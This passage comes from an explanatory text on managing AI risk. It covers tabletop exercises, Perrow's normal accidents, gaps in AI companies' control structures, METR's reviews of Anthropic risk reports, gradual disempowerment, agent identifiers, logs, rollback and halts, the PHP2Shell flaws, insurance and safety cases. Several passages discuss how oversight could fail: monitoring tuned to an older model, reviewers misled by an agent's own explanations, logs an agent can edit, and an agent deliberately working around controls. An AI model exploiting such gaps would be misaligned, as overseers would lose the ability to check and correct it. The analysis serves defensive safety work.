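Where there is too little data for a simulation, people can talk through the failure in a *tabletop exercise*. An organiser reveals a crisis in stages to the people who would have to respond, and at each stage they say what they would do, whom they would call and what they would need to know. For example, the organiser might first tell them that at 9 am the AI that prioritises ambulance calls started to rank chest pain too low, and then that at 9.40 a neighbouring region reported the same fault.

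An exercise like this can reveal a dependency that no database contains. Two hospitals may each plan to borrow the same 20 nurses, or the only person with permission to switch off the system may be on holiday. Exercises also cost little and can cover events that have never happened. Financial regulators use them too, even though they have plenty of data. Alongside the 2027 stress test, the Bank of England is preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once.

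The organiser chooses the crisis, however, and may choose the wrong one. In 2016, the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. The exercise showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, but the government did not act on all of the lessons. The public inquiry into Covid-19 later concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

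People also tend to perform better in a tabletop exercise than in a crisis. They have the right colleagues in the room, they know that something is about to go wrong, and they can say "we would switch to paper" without having to do it. When the exercise is about AI, an hour of discussion also cannot reproduce thousands of automated decisions per minute. The ambulance system might rank several hundred more calls while the participants are agreeing to suspend it.

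Organisers can correct some of this by combining the methods. They could time how long staff take to notice a fault and switch to paper, then use those times as the reaction rules in a simple simulation of calls, ambulances and beds. Two groups could work through the same crisis separately to show how much the outcome depends on who takes part. If the simulation predicts that beds will run out before anyone has noticed the fault, the next exercise can start from that point.

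## Assessing the institutions in charge

Participants in such an exercise may find they disagree about who has the authority to suspend the ambulance software. The supplier can switch it off, the control-room manager is responsible for the service, and a regional director signed the contract. If each expects one of the others to decide, the software keeps running.

An organisation can be dangerous even when its equipment works. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board, while an American radar plane was in the air to direct them all. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) found no major equipment failure behind the deaths. One controller on the radar plane was responsible for aircraft inside the no-fly zone, and another for aircraft on their way to it. Helicopter crews habitually stayed on the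 en-route controller's frequency after entering the zone, so neither controller was clearly in charge of them, and the fighter pilots could not hear them. Snook called this slow departure of daily work from written procedure *practical drift*.

Pressure to save time or money makes institutions drift towards accepting more risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they and their managers accepted that amount of damage as normal and judged the next flight against it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the *normalisation of deviance*. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. A seal failed,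 and seven astronauts died. The risk had been growing for years as people accepted more damage, while most of them thought they were following the rules.

AI companies also work under commercial pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a critic, Nathan Calvin. One of Calvin's objections was that the company's latest safety policy dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model. He also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. That may be true, but once keeping up with competitors is a safety goal, it is hard for anyone inside the company to say when it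 should fall behind.

### Whether some accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, doubted that good management could prevent every accident of this kind. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested it was shut, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators came to believe that the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. Small faults like these happen in every plant, but here they combined in a way that the operators could not work out in time.

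Perrow sorted systems by two properties. In a system with *complex interactions*, the parts affect one another in ways people do not expect or cannot observe. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little time to stop and think.

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Post office | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power station |

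Perrow thought serious accidents were "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that the design made them inevitable, even if rare. People running a complex system need the freedom to improvise on the spot, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan immediately, and an organisation can't fully do both. Extra safeguards may not help, since they add new interactions. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

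Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied by studying organisations that seemed to manage anyway, such as air traffic control centres and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, orders normally come down through the ranks, but when landings get busy, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crew therefore switches between the two kinds of authority. Sailors also have good reason to admit mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, the airborne planes landed elsewhere until somebody found it, and the officers commended the sailor the next day.

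Scott Sagan then compared the two theories with the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired, so pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A safeguard had nearly caused an accident, much as Perrow would have expected, and Sagan mostly sided with Perrow.

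The dispute is hard to settle because an accident-free decade fits either theory. For AI, I think the more useful part of Perrow's argument is the distinction between complexity and coupling. Nobody knows how to make a large language model's behaviour simple, but a hospital or a bank, unlike the operators of a nuclear reactor, can often loosen the coupling around it, for instance by letting an agent's changes take effect the next morning.

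### Two ways to examine an organisation

Aircraft carriers are easier to study than most AI companies because the navy let researchers on board. *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA), a method related to STPA that Cody Fleming developed at MIT in 2015, needs only a written description of how a system is supposed to work, so it doesn't require that kind of access. The analyst turns each statement in the description into a control loop, identifying who acts, on what, and with what information. The analyst then checks whether someone is responsible for each duty that safety depends on, and whether two controllers could give conflicting orders.

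Suppose a hospital's policy on AI-drafted letters includes the line "the program will be withdrawn if it proves unsafe". An analyst using STECA would ask who withdraws it, what counts as unsafe, and how that person would hear about a wrong dose. If the answer to any of these questions is missing from the policy, the analyst records the gap rather than guessing.

The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, examines what happens when everyone has a duty and carries it out tolerably well. The analyst lists the activities that make up the work and describes each under up to six headings: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it, and how much time it has. One activity often needs another's output, so variation in the first can pass to the second.

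In a hypothetical case, a doctor usually has 30 minutes at the end of a shift to check 15 letters, at two minutes each. After an update, the program writes slightly longer letters, which take two and a half minutes each. One busy day there are 20 letters, and a ward round overruns, leaving only 20 minutes to check them. Any one of these changes alone would leave the doctor with at least two-thirds of the time needed, but together they leave 20 minutes for 50 minutes' work, or 40%, and the doctor starts to skim. Hollnagel calls this *resonance* because ordinary variations reinforce one another as waves do. Investigators looking for a faulty part would find none, because no single activity has failed.

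### What AI developers' rules leave out

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied both methods, along with STPA, to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent on the company's own software. They asked whether people could still limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They based the company on public material, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, risk reports, and Californian and European law.

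The STECA analysis found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public record was fairly detailed about the controls closest to the agent, such as restrictions on what it can run. It was much thinner on who sets policy. For four duties, the researchers could not find a named holder:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of AI
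- reporting incidents

California law requires the risk assessment and the quarterly summaries, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible for them. Among the powers that were assigned, an executive-level safety officer could widen deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before its full audit, but nobody had a matching power to narrow it. In an organisation under commercial pressure, the power to narrow deployment most needs an owner. Without one, an engineer who wants to slow deployment has to find out whom to ask.

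Carlucci and colleagues caution that a company may well have someone who can pause a model, even if it hasn't said so publicly. Because they analysed a composite of three companies, the gaps they found can't be attributed to any particular one. The composite could also hide gaps, because a duty that only one of the three companies has assigned would presumably count as assigned. The researchers also expect that other analysts would have drawn the control structure differently.

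The FRAM analysis suggested how missing ownership could do harm over time. The same policies shape how staff instruct the agent, what it may do, how they review its work and how closely the company monitors it. Over some months, managers grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, so every layer of protection weakens at once, an organisational version of common-cause failure.

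A model upgrade can immediately open a similar gap if the company has tuned its monitoring to the old model. Human reviewers read the agent's explanation of its code alongside the code itself, so even a careful reviewer may check only whether the code does what the agent intended, and not whether the code should do that.

These are hypotheses, because Hollnagel designed FRAM for people who watch the work being done, and Carlucci and colleagues worked only from published accounts of how it was meant to be done. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do a decent job, so it would miss an agent that was deliberately working around the controls.

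### What an outside reviewer could confirm

Some outsiders can examine more than published rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviews parts of the reports in which Anthropic explains why it considers the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models probably do not have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

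Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Because this estimate rests mainly on limited capability, it has to be revisited with every stronger model. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

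Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument held together but could not inspect the company's records or watch its staff at work. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Carlucci and colleagues had warned of the opposite possibility, that an organisation might be better than its public documents suggest.

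Insiders can miss problems too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on what the report means for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content. The company then raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team much deeper access, similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with a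 lot of uncertainty, that AI use in research accounted for most of the acceleration.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the missing material, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

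The October review, written with little access, had no redactions. Deeper access therefore let METR learn more but left everyone else less able to check its reasoning. The public now has to trust METR's judgement where it previously had to trust Anthropic's, which is an improvement as long as METR is willing to disagree, as it has been so far. METR (2026) originally found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

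In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers much of the talk about auditing AI companies premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. The gaps that Carlucci and colleagues identify would be easier to start with. For example, an evaluator with access could check in an afternoon whether a named person can pause a model and has ever done so.

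### Harm without a culprit

A company with clear duties and honest reports can still contribute to a problem it doesn't control. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, describes such problems as *structural* risks, which arise when a technology changes people's situation so that reasonable choices lead to harm. The paper argues that people usually sort AI risks into misuse and accidents, and in both cases look for the person or machine that made the last mistake.

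One example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles, a country might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and keep them on higher alert. This would make an accidental war more likely, even if the AI worked perfectly and nobody misused it.

The situation also influences the technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber crash in Tempe, where the company had disabled the car's emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving. They connect such choices to Uber's fear of falling behind in the race to build self-driving cars. Replacing one engineer would probably have changed little if the next one faced the same competitive pressure.

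### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a much larger structural argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They are concerned that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers.
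2. AI will be able to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push institutions to replace people, even where their leaders would rather not.
4. Votes and laws will not fully make up for the lost dependence, because institutions that no longer need people can also reshape the rules.
5. Influence lost in one area is harder to win back in others. Companies that no longer need workers, for example, can still lobby governments and pay for the media that voters rely on.

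In the average OECD country, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, and most of that comes from wages. A government that depends on wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. It would lose much of that reason if its revenue came mainly from a few companies running data centres. Rulers also need the consent of their soldiers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and obedient machines would remove that need.

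Oil states are the closest historical test, since they too can live on revenue that takes few workers to produce, but the evidence is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that it did after the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a model democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before the money came. Its example is encouraging for countries with good institutions now, though AI might replace teachers, judges and soldiers, which oil never did in Norway.

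The state already provides well for many people with little economic power, such as children, pensioners and people too ill to work. This counts against the fourth premise because it shows that law and moral conviction can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But these groups have working relatives who vote and pay taxes, and most workers expect to be old one day. It is unclear how well the protection would hold if nearly everyone had little economic power.

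An economist might object to the second premise on the grounds that people will always have something to trade. Even if AI is better at everything, it is more productive to use it where its advantage is largest and leave other tasks to people. This principle, *comparative advantage*, implies that there are gains from trade, but it does not determine how high wages will be. If software can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for £2, few employers will pay a person much more than that to do it. People might keep better-paid jobs in which customers want a human being, such as nursing or teaching, but nobody knows how many such jobs there would be.

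A more hopeful objection is that AI could give people more influence. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, voters could follow what governments do far better than they can today. I find this partly persuasive, but it assumes that people can afford good advisers and still have some leverage for the advisers to use. Loyal agents may also make a collective problem worse, as Ana's and Ben's did with their restaurant bookings.

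Governments could also tax AI companies and share the proceeds. That would prevent poverty, but a payment that a government can cut gives people less security than a wage that an employer must offer. Giving everyone shares in the companies would be somewhat better, since shareholders can vote and sue, but they would still depend on courts to enforce their rights.

The first three premises are enough to show that most people's bargaining power could fall, which seems to me a reasonable worry. The claim that people could lose control permanently also needs the last two premises, which are much less certain. Societies have extended rights to people with little power before, though usually after those people found a way to make themselves hard to ignore.

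### What could be measured

The share of decisions that an institution makes without human review can be a badly misleading early sign of gradual disempowerment, because it ignores how much each decision matters. Suppose two councils each make 1,000 decisions a week, 900 about changes of address and 100 about stopping somebody's benefits. The first council automates the address changes and has its staff decide about benefits, so 90% of its decisions get no human review. The second does the opposite, so its figure is only 10%. The second council looks far safer by this measure, even though software alone decides whose benefits to stop.

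The indicator would be more useful if it covered only decisions with serious consequences, and if the council also measured how often reviewers change the result. If a reviewer never disagrees with the AI system, the system may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Figures from AI companies have the same weakness. For example, one item on Calvin's list was that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, but that figure alone doesn't show how important those tasks are or whether a person could take them back.

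Carlucci and colleagues suggest indicators for drift inside a company, such as the number and age of exceptions to its rules, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the time it takes someone to act on an alert. Because some of this data could help an attacker, they propose publishing only summaries and giving an auditor the full data. For society as a whole, one possible indicator is the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. This share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population or a cut in income tax, so a fall would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that AI was the cause.

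None of these figures would show whether people still form their own opinions about what institutions should do. If most voters got their news and advice from AI, officials might faithfully follow public opinion that the AI had done much to shape.

The ability to reverse a decision may be the best thing to measure, because it matters whichever theory is right. An institution could record how many people appeal, how many win, and how long they wait for a remedy. But appeals only deal with individual cases, and the institution may no longer be able to work without the software. The second council could test this by having its staff decide a week's benefit cases without it. If they managed, the council would know that it could still take the work back, but not whether it would choose to after budgeting for fewer staff.

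## Building safeguards outside the model

A council that can go back to making benefit decisions without the software has a safeguard that works whichever model it uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort such safeguards by when they act. It divides the path to harm into five steps: an AI capability is developed, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully or carelessly, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Training a model to refuse requests, or restricting who can use it, acts on the first two steps. *Adaptation* takes those steps as given and acts on the other three, by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the damage.

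In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails tailored to the staff of an arms manufacturer, then sells the stolen designs to a hostile state. To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. The threat of prison is also a way to avoid the attack, because it can deter the criminal beforehand. To defend itself, the company could train staff to spot such emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, it could keep false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer can't rely on what it has bought.

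The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose that criminals send the company 1,000 such emails a year, 1% of them succeed and each theft costs £100,000, for a total of £1 million. Halving the number of emails, the success rate and the cost of each theft would cut the total to £125,000. Each halving reduces the total by the same proportion, but the first is the easiest for criminals to undo. AI makes emails so easy to write that a criminal who finds half as many names can write to each person twice.

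### Making agents answerable

Deterrence works only if somebody can find the culprit, which is harder when an AI agent carried out the act. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to road safety. Training a model is like teaching people to drive, but roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates.

An *agent identifier* is a unique code for one running copy of an agent, like a number plate for a car. It has a cryptographic signature so that other agents can't fake it. A trusted intermediary can hold the name of the person or company responsible and disclose it only when there is good reason, such as legal action. If a patient's agent started ten helpers that booked 40 appointments at a clinic, a shared identifier would let the clinic link all the bookings.

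Identifiers need wide adoption, since the companies that run agents have to issue them and clinics, banks and shops have to ask for them. A criminal could steal an identifier, or run an agent that poses as a person. Official-looking credentials can also mislead people. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that websites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than sites without it. The main privacy concern is a loss of anonymity, which could discourage whistleblowers.

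An *activity log* records what an agent read and did, and when. The clinic can use the identifier to find out whose agent made the 40 bookings, while the log can show whether the user asked for them or a malicious web page tricked the agent. The company that runs the agent is best placed to keep the log. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer may not keep one, in which case the only records are at the services the agent visited. A log is also of little use if the agent can edit it. Logs are probably the most invasive of these safeguards, because a full record of a calendar agent's work would include medical appointments and messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. A leak could also show attackers which agents are worth hijacking.

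The third tool is *rollback*, or undoing what an agent did. A service can save a copy of the earlier state or delay the final effect. For example, the clinic could keep every booking provisional for an hour. Rollback is useful even if nobody else adopts it, but the service has to keep data that the user may have wanted to delete. It also can't undo effects outside the computer, such as Bob having read the email about his colleague's treatment. Shops may resist rollback because they can't plan their stock if orders are often reversed, and easy reversal may make users and developers careless. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for it like insurance, with a premium or an excess.

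Companies have built parts of this, mainly for shopping and programming. In October 2025, Visa announced a protocol that lets a shop check a signature to tell an approved shopping agent from other automated visitors. A month earlier, Google had published a protocol in which users sign a record of what their agent may buy. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves files before it edits them so that the user can undo the edits, but this doesn't cover changes made by the commands it runs. None of these gives an agent one identity that a clinic, a bank and a shop would all accept.

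Researchers have also tested a way to trace agents that never registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a protocol in which an investigator feeds the agent distinctive text, and the company hosting the agent searches its records for that text to find the account. Detection was nearly perfect when nobody tried to evade it. For agents that paraphrase or filter what they read, the researchers used markers based on meaning rather than exact words, and these still worked well. The method doesn't reveal anyone's identity until there is something to investigate, but it can't trace a downloaded model that a criminal runs on their own machine, because no hosting company has records to search.

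### Limits, halts and fallbacks

Finding the responsible person may take days, but software can do a lot of damage in minutes. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Staff tried to stop the orders by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, but this spread the fault to those servers.

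Three safeguards could have reduced that loss. A *permission limit*, such as a cap on the total value of the firm's trades, restricts the damage whatever the cause. An agent that can spend only £200 a day can't lose more than that, whether it misunderstood its user or a criminal hijacked it. Other limits, like the rules for the calendar agent, restrict where data may go. But tight limits create more requests for exceptions, and somebody who approves 50 a day may stop reading them.

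An *automatic halt* stops the system when a measurement crosses a threshold. Setting the threshold means choosing between false alarms and missed failures. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor halts the agent whenever an action looks suspicious. The company could choose between two settings:

| Setting | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
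|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| Relaxed | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The sensitive setting prevents three more failures but raises 90 more false alarms. If each false alarm costs £50 of staff time, the extra alarms cost £4,500, so the setting is worth using only if a missed failure costs more than £1,500. That is probably true for a bank's payment agent but not for an agent that sorts holiday photos.

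This assumes that people take every alarm seriously. Chan and colleagues caution that people may ignore warnings that come too often. If staff facing 109 alarms a day dismissed half of the real ones, the sensitive setting would stop only four or five harmful actions, fewer than the relaxed setting.

A halt also needs a *fallback procedure*, a way to carry on without the system. Switching off the software that ranks ambulance calls is safe only if the control room can rank them by hand. Knight's staff had to improvise a fallback, and it made things worse. A second AI provider may serve as a fallback if it doesn't share the first one's fault. Chan and colleagues also propose separate *agent channels*, which would let a service shut out agents during an emergency while people continued to use it. The clinic could then stop a flood of automated bookings and still answer the telephone.

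### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, much of the web needed an emergency repair because of two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. PHP runs on 69.3% of the websites whose server language the survey company W3Techs can identify (David, 2026, *Check Your PHP Version*).

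A developer had found the first signs of one of the vulnerabilities in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody then knew how to exploit it, and that every fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus but could not agree on this one, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, which funds work on the language, calls this delay a "structural failure".

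On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way to attack servers through the flaw, and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying fault. Wiz, another security firm, reported its own attacks on 24 August. David notes that Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, and went from discovering the flaw to breaking into the widely used website programs WordPress and Drupal in two days. Three teams reported the same flaw within two weeks, so a capable attacker could probably have found it too.

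The defenders gave the repair to the biggest web hosts first and planned to publish it on 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' official identifiers began to circulate online, so the team brought the release forward. A developer, Daniel Scherzer, published the code at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). The updates came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a request resembling an attack that had already reached the firm's decoy servers at 21:57 UTC on 20 October.

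| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First signs of a flaw to a known attack | About two years |
| Report of the attack to public repair | 71 days |
| Leak of the identifiers to public repair | Just under 23 hours |
| Leak of the identifiers to the first suspicious request at OffSeq | About 7 hours |

The leak can't explain every early attack, because *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Website operators, including government agencies and media organisations, took services offline while they updated them. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this precaution does not show that anyone had broken in.

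#### What set the pace

A developer had noticed the problem in 2024, but the defence was delayed for most of this time because the team lacked a reason to prioritise it, a way to settle disagreements and enough people who understood the inner workings of PHP. Proof of an attack immediately gave the team a reason to prioritise it, and the foundation says the team is now moving towards majority decisions.

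AI has made the shortage of people worse in one respect. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors.

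Distribution went much better. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits early, confidential work with the largest hosts for preventing many break-ins. Concentrated hosting helps here because one host can update a vast number of websites. Repairing the rest of the web takes far longer. PHP also runs on old routers and storage devices, and many of their owners may not know it is there.

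The defenders were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. On 26 October the security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote that none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work and that there was no evidence yet of breaches. With the same 23-hour delay, a flaw that was easier to exploit could have led to breaches.

The first repair was also incomplete. In November, the PHP team fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left over from October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Someone had made another flaw public two days after the October release, and its repair was still pending about four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

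Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins doesn't show that it did, because operators had to decide before they knew how hard the attack was. If a day offline costs a company £10,000 and a break-in would cost £1 million, closing the site for a day makes sense whenever the chance of a break-in that day is above 1%. On 21 October, attacks were under way and there was no reliable estimate of how likely they were to succeed, so closing for the day seems to me reasonable for a government database but not for a restaurant's online menu.

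### Liability and insurance

PHP is free, and Whittaker complains that big technology companies don't pay their share of its upkeep. People tend to spend too little on safety when somebody else bears most of the loss. *Liability*, a legal duty to compensate the people harmed, can lead them to spend more.

Suppose a company that sells letter-drafting software to hospitals could add a dose check for £30,000 a year, cutting the yearly chance of a £1 million harm from 5% to 1%. The check would prevent an average of £40,000 of harm a year. A company that expected to pay full compensation would add it, but one that expected to pay half would not, because it would save only £20,000 a year. A company with just £200,000 in assets would save even less, £8,000 a year, because it would go bankrupt before paying the full compensation.

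Compulsory insurance would solve that last problem. Before the insurer's costs and profit, cover would cost £10,000 a year with the dose check and £50,000 without it, so the company would save money by adding the check. But this requires the insurer to know which customers have the check. If it can't tell, and half of them do, it has to charge everyone £30,000, and adding the check no longer lowers a company's premium. Records of what agents do could help here too. Chan and colleagues suggest that insurers could use data on how often overseers reject an agent's actions to price its reliability.

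EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to show that a program was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The directive exempts free software developed outside commercial activity, which probably includes PHP itself. A company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable, so it has a reason to help pay for repairs.

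Insurance works best for losses that are frequent and unrelated. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about £10 million in an average year, and its payouts exceed £20 million less than once a century. If all the customers instead use the same model, which fails for everyone once a century, the average yearly cost is still £10 million, but the insurer owes £1 billion in the year the model fails. It would have to keep that much available, charge far more for cover, or refuse to insure this kind of loss. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can add to business policies to exclude harm from generative AI.

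Insurers also find rare failures hard to price. If a model has a 1% chance of a disastrous failure each year, it has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one. If the annual chance is 5%, it still has a 36% chance of doing so. An insurer would therefore learn little about the right premium from 20 years without a failure, and no current model will be in use for that long.

Governments have backed insurance for other risks of this kind. After IRA bombs led insurers to withdraw cover for terrorism in Britain, the industry set up a shared fund in 1993, and the government promised to pay if the fund ran out. A similar scheme for AI would make cover available, but if it charged careful and careless companies the same, they would have much less reason to be careful.

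### Whether resilience excuses developers

If hospitals learn to cope with bad models, developers may feel less pressure to make good ones. Developers would keep the profits while hospitals, banks and volunteers paid for the defences. This is the same problem as the carelessness that easy rollback encourages. I think it is serious, particularly because a developer can point to defences it didn't pay for.

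Bernardi and colleagues reply that prevention will always be incomplete. Some developers release models without safeguards, others release weights that let users remove the safeguards, and thieves may steal weights that developers keep private. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers. Training also gets cheaper. In 2020 the computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule for every developer of a given capability would therefore eventually have to cover very small companies, and perhaps individuals. Once people have downloaded a model, defence and remedy may be the only options.

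This reply shows that resilience is necessary, but safeguards in the model are still just as useful. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that developers of general-purpose models could take. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. Support was similarly strong for risk assessments before release and for sharing incident reports. These are opinions rather than measured effects, and they assume that the law would require the measures and that developers would carry them out well.

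Model safeguards also give everyone else more time. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release powerful models in stages so that others can prepare, much as the largest web hosts prepared before the PHP flaws became public.

The shares of attacks that get past each kind of protection multiply, as they did with the measures against phishing. If a model's safeguards stop 90% of attacks and a hospital's defences stop 90% of the rest, 1% get through. A developer that dropped its safeguards because hospitals were well defended would raise that to 10%, and the hospital might not find out about the change until the attacks arrived.

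## Judging whether a deployment is safe enough

A hospital that relies on a developer's safeguards should write that assumption down, along with everything else that has to be true for its patients to be safe. Engineers do this in a *safety case*, which starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. They argue for this claim by breaking it into smaller ones, each of which needs evidence. They also record the doubts they could not remove.

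For example, the claim "this software will rarely cause a patient to get the wrong dose" might rest on two smaller claims, that the software seldom writes a wrong dose and that a doctor catches most of the wrong doses it does write. Somebody who disagrees with the conclusion can then look for the faulty step, which is hard to do with a folder of test results.

### From reactors to language models

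The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a reactor fire at Windscale. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing technology, so the regulator sets goals and the operator has to show how it meets them. Other British industries followed, usually after a disaster. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

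Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea for developers who want to show that their AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They described four kinds of argument:

- inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions
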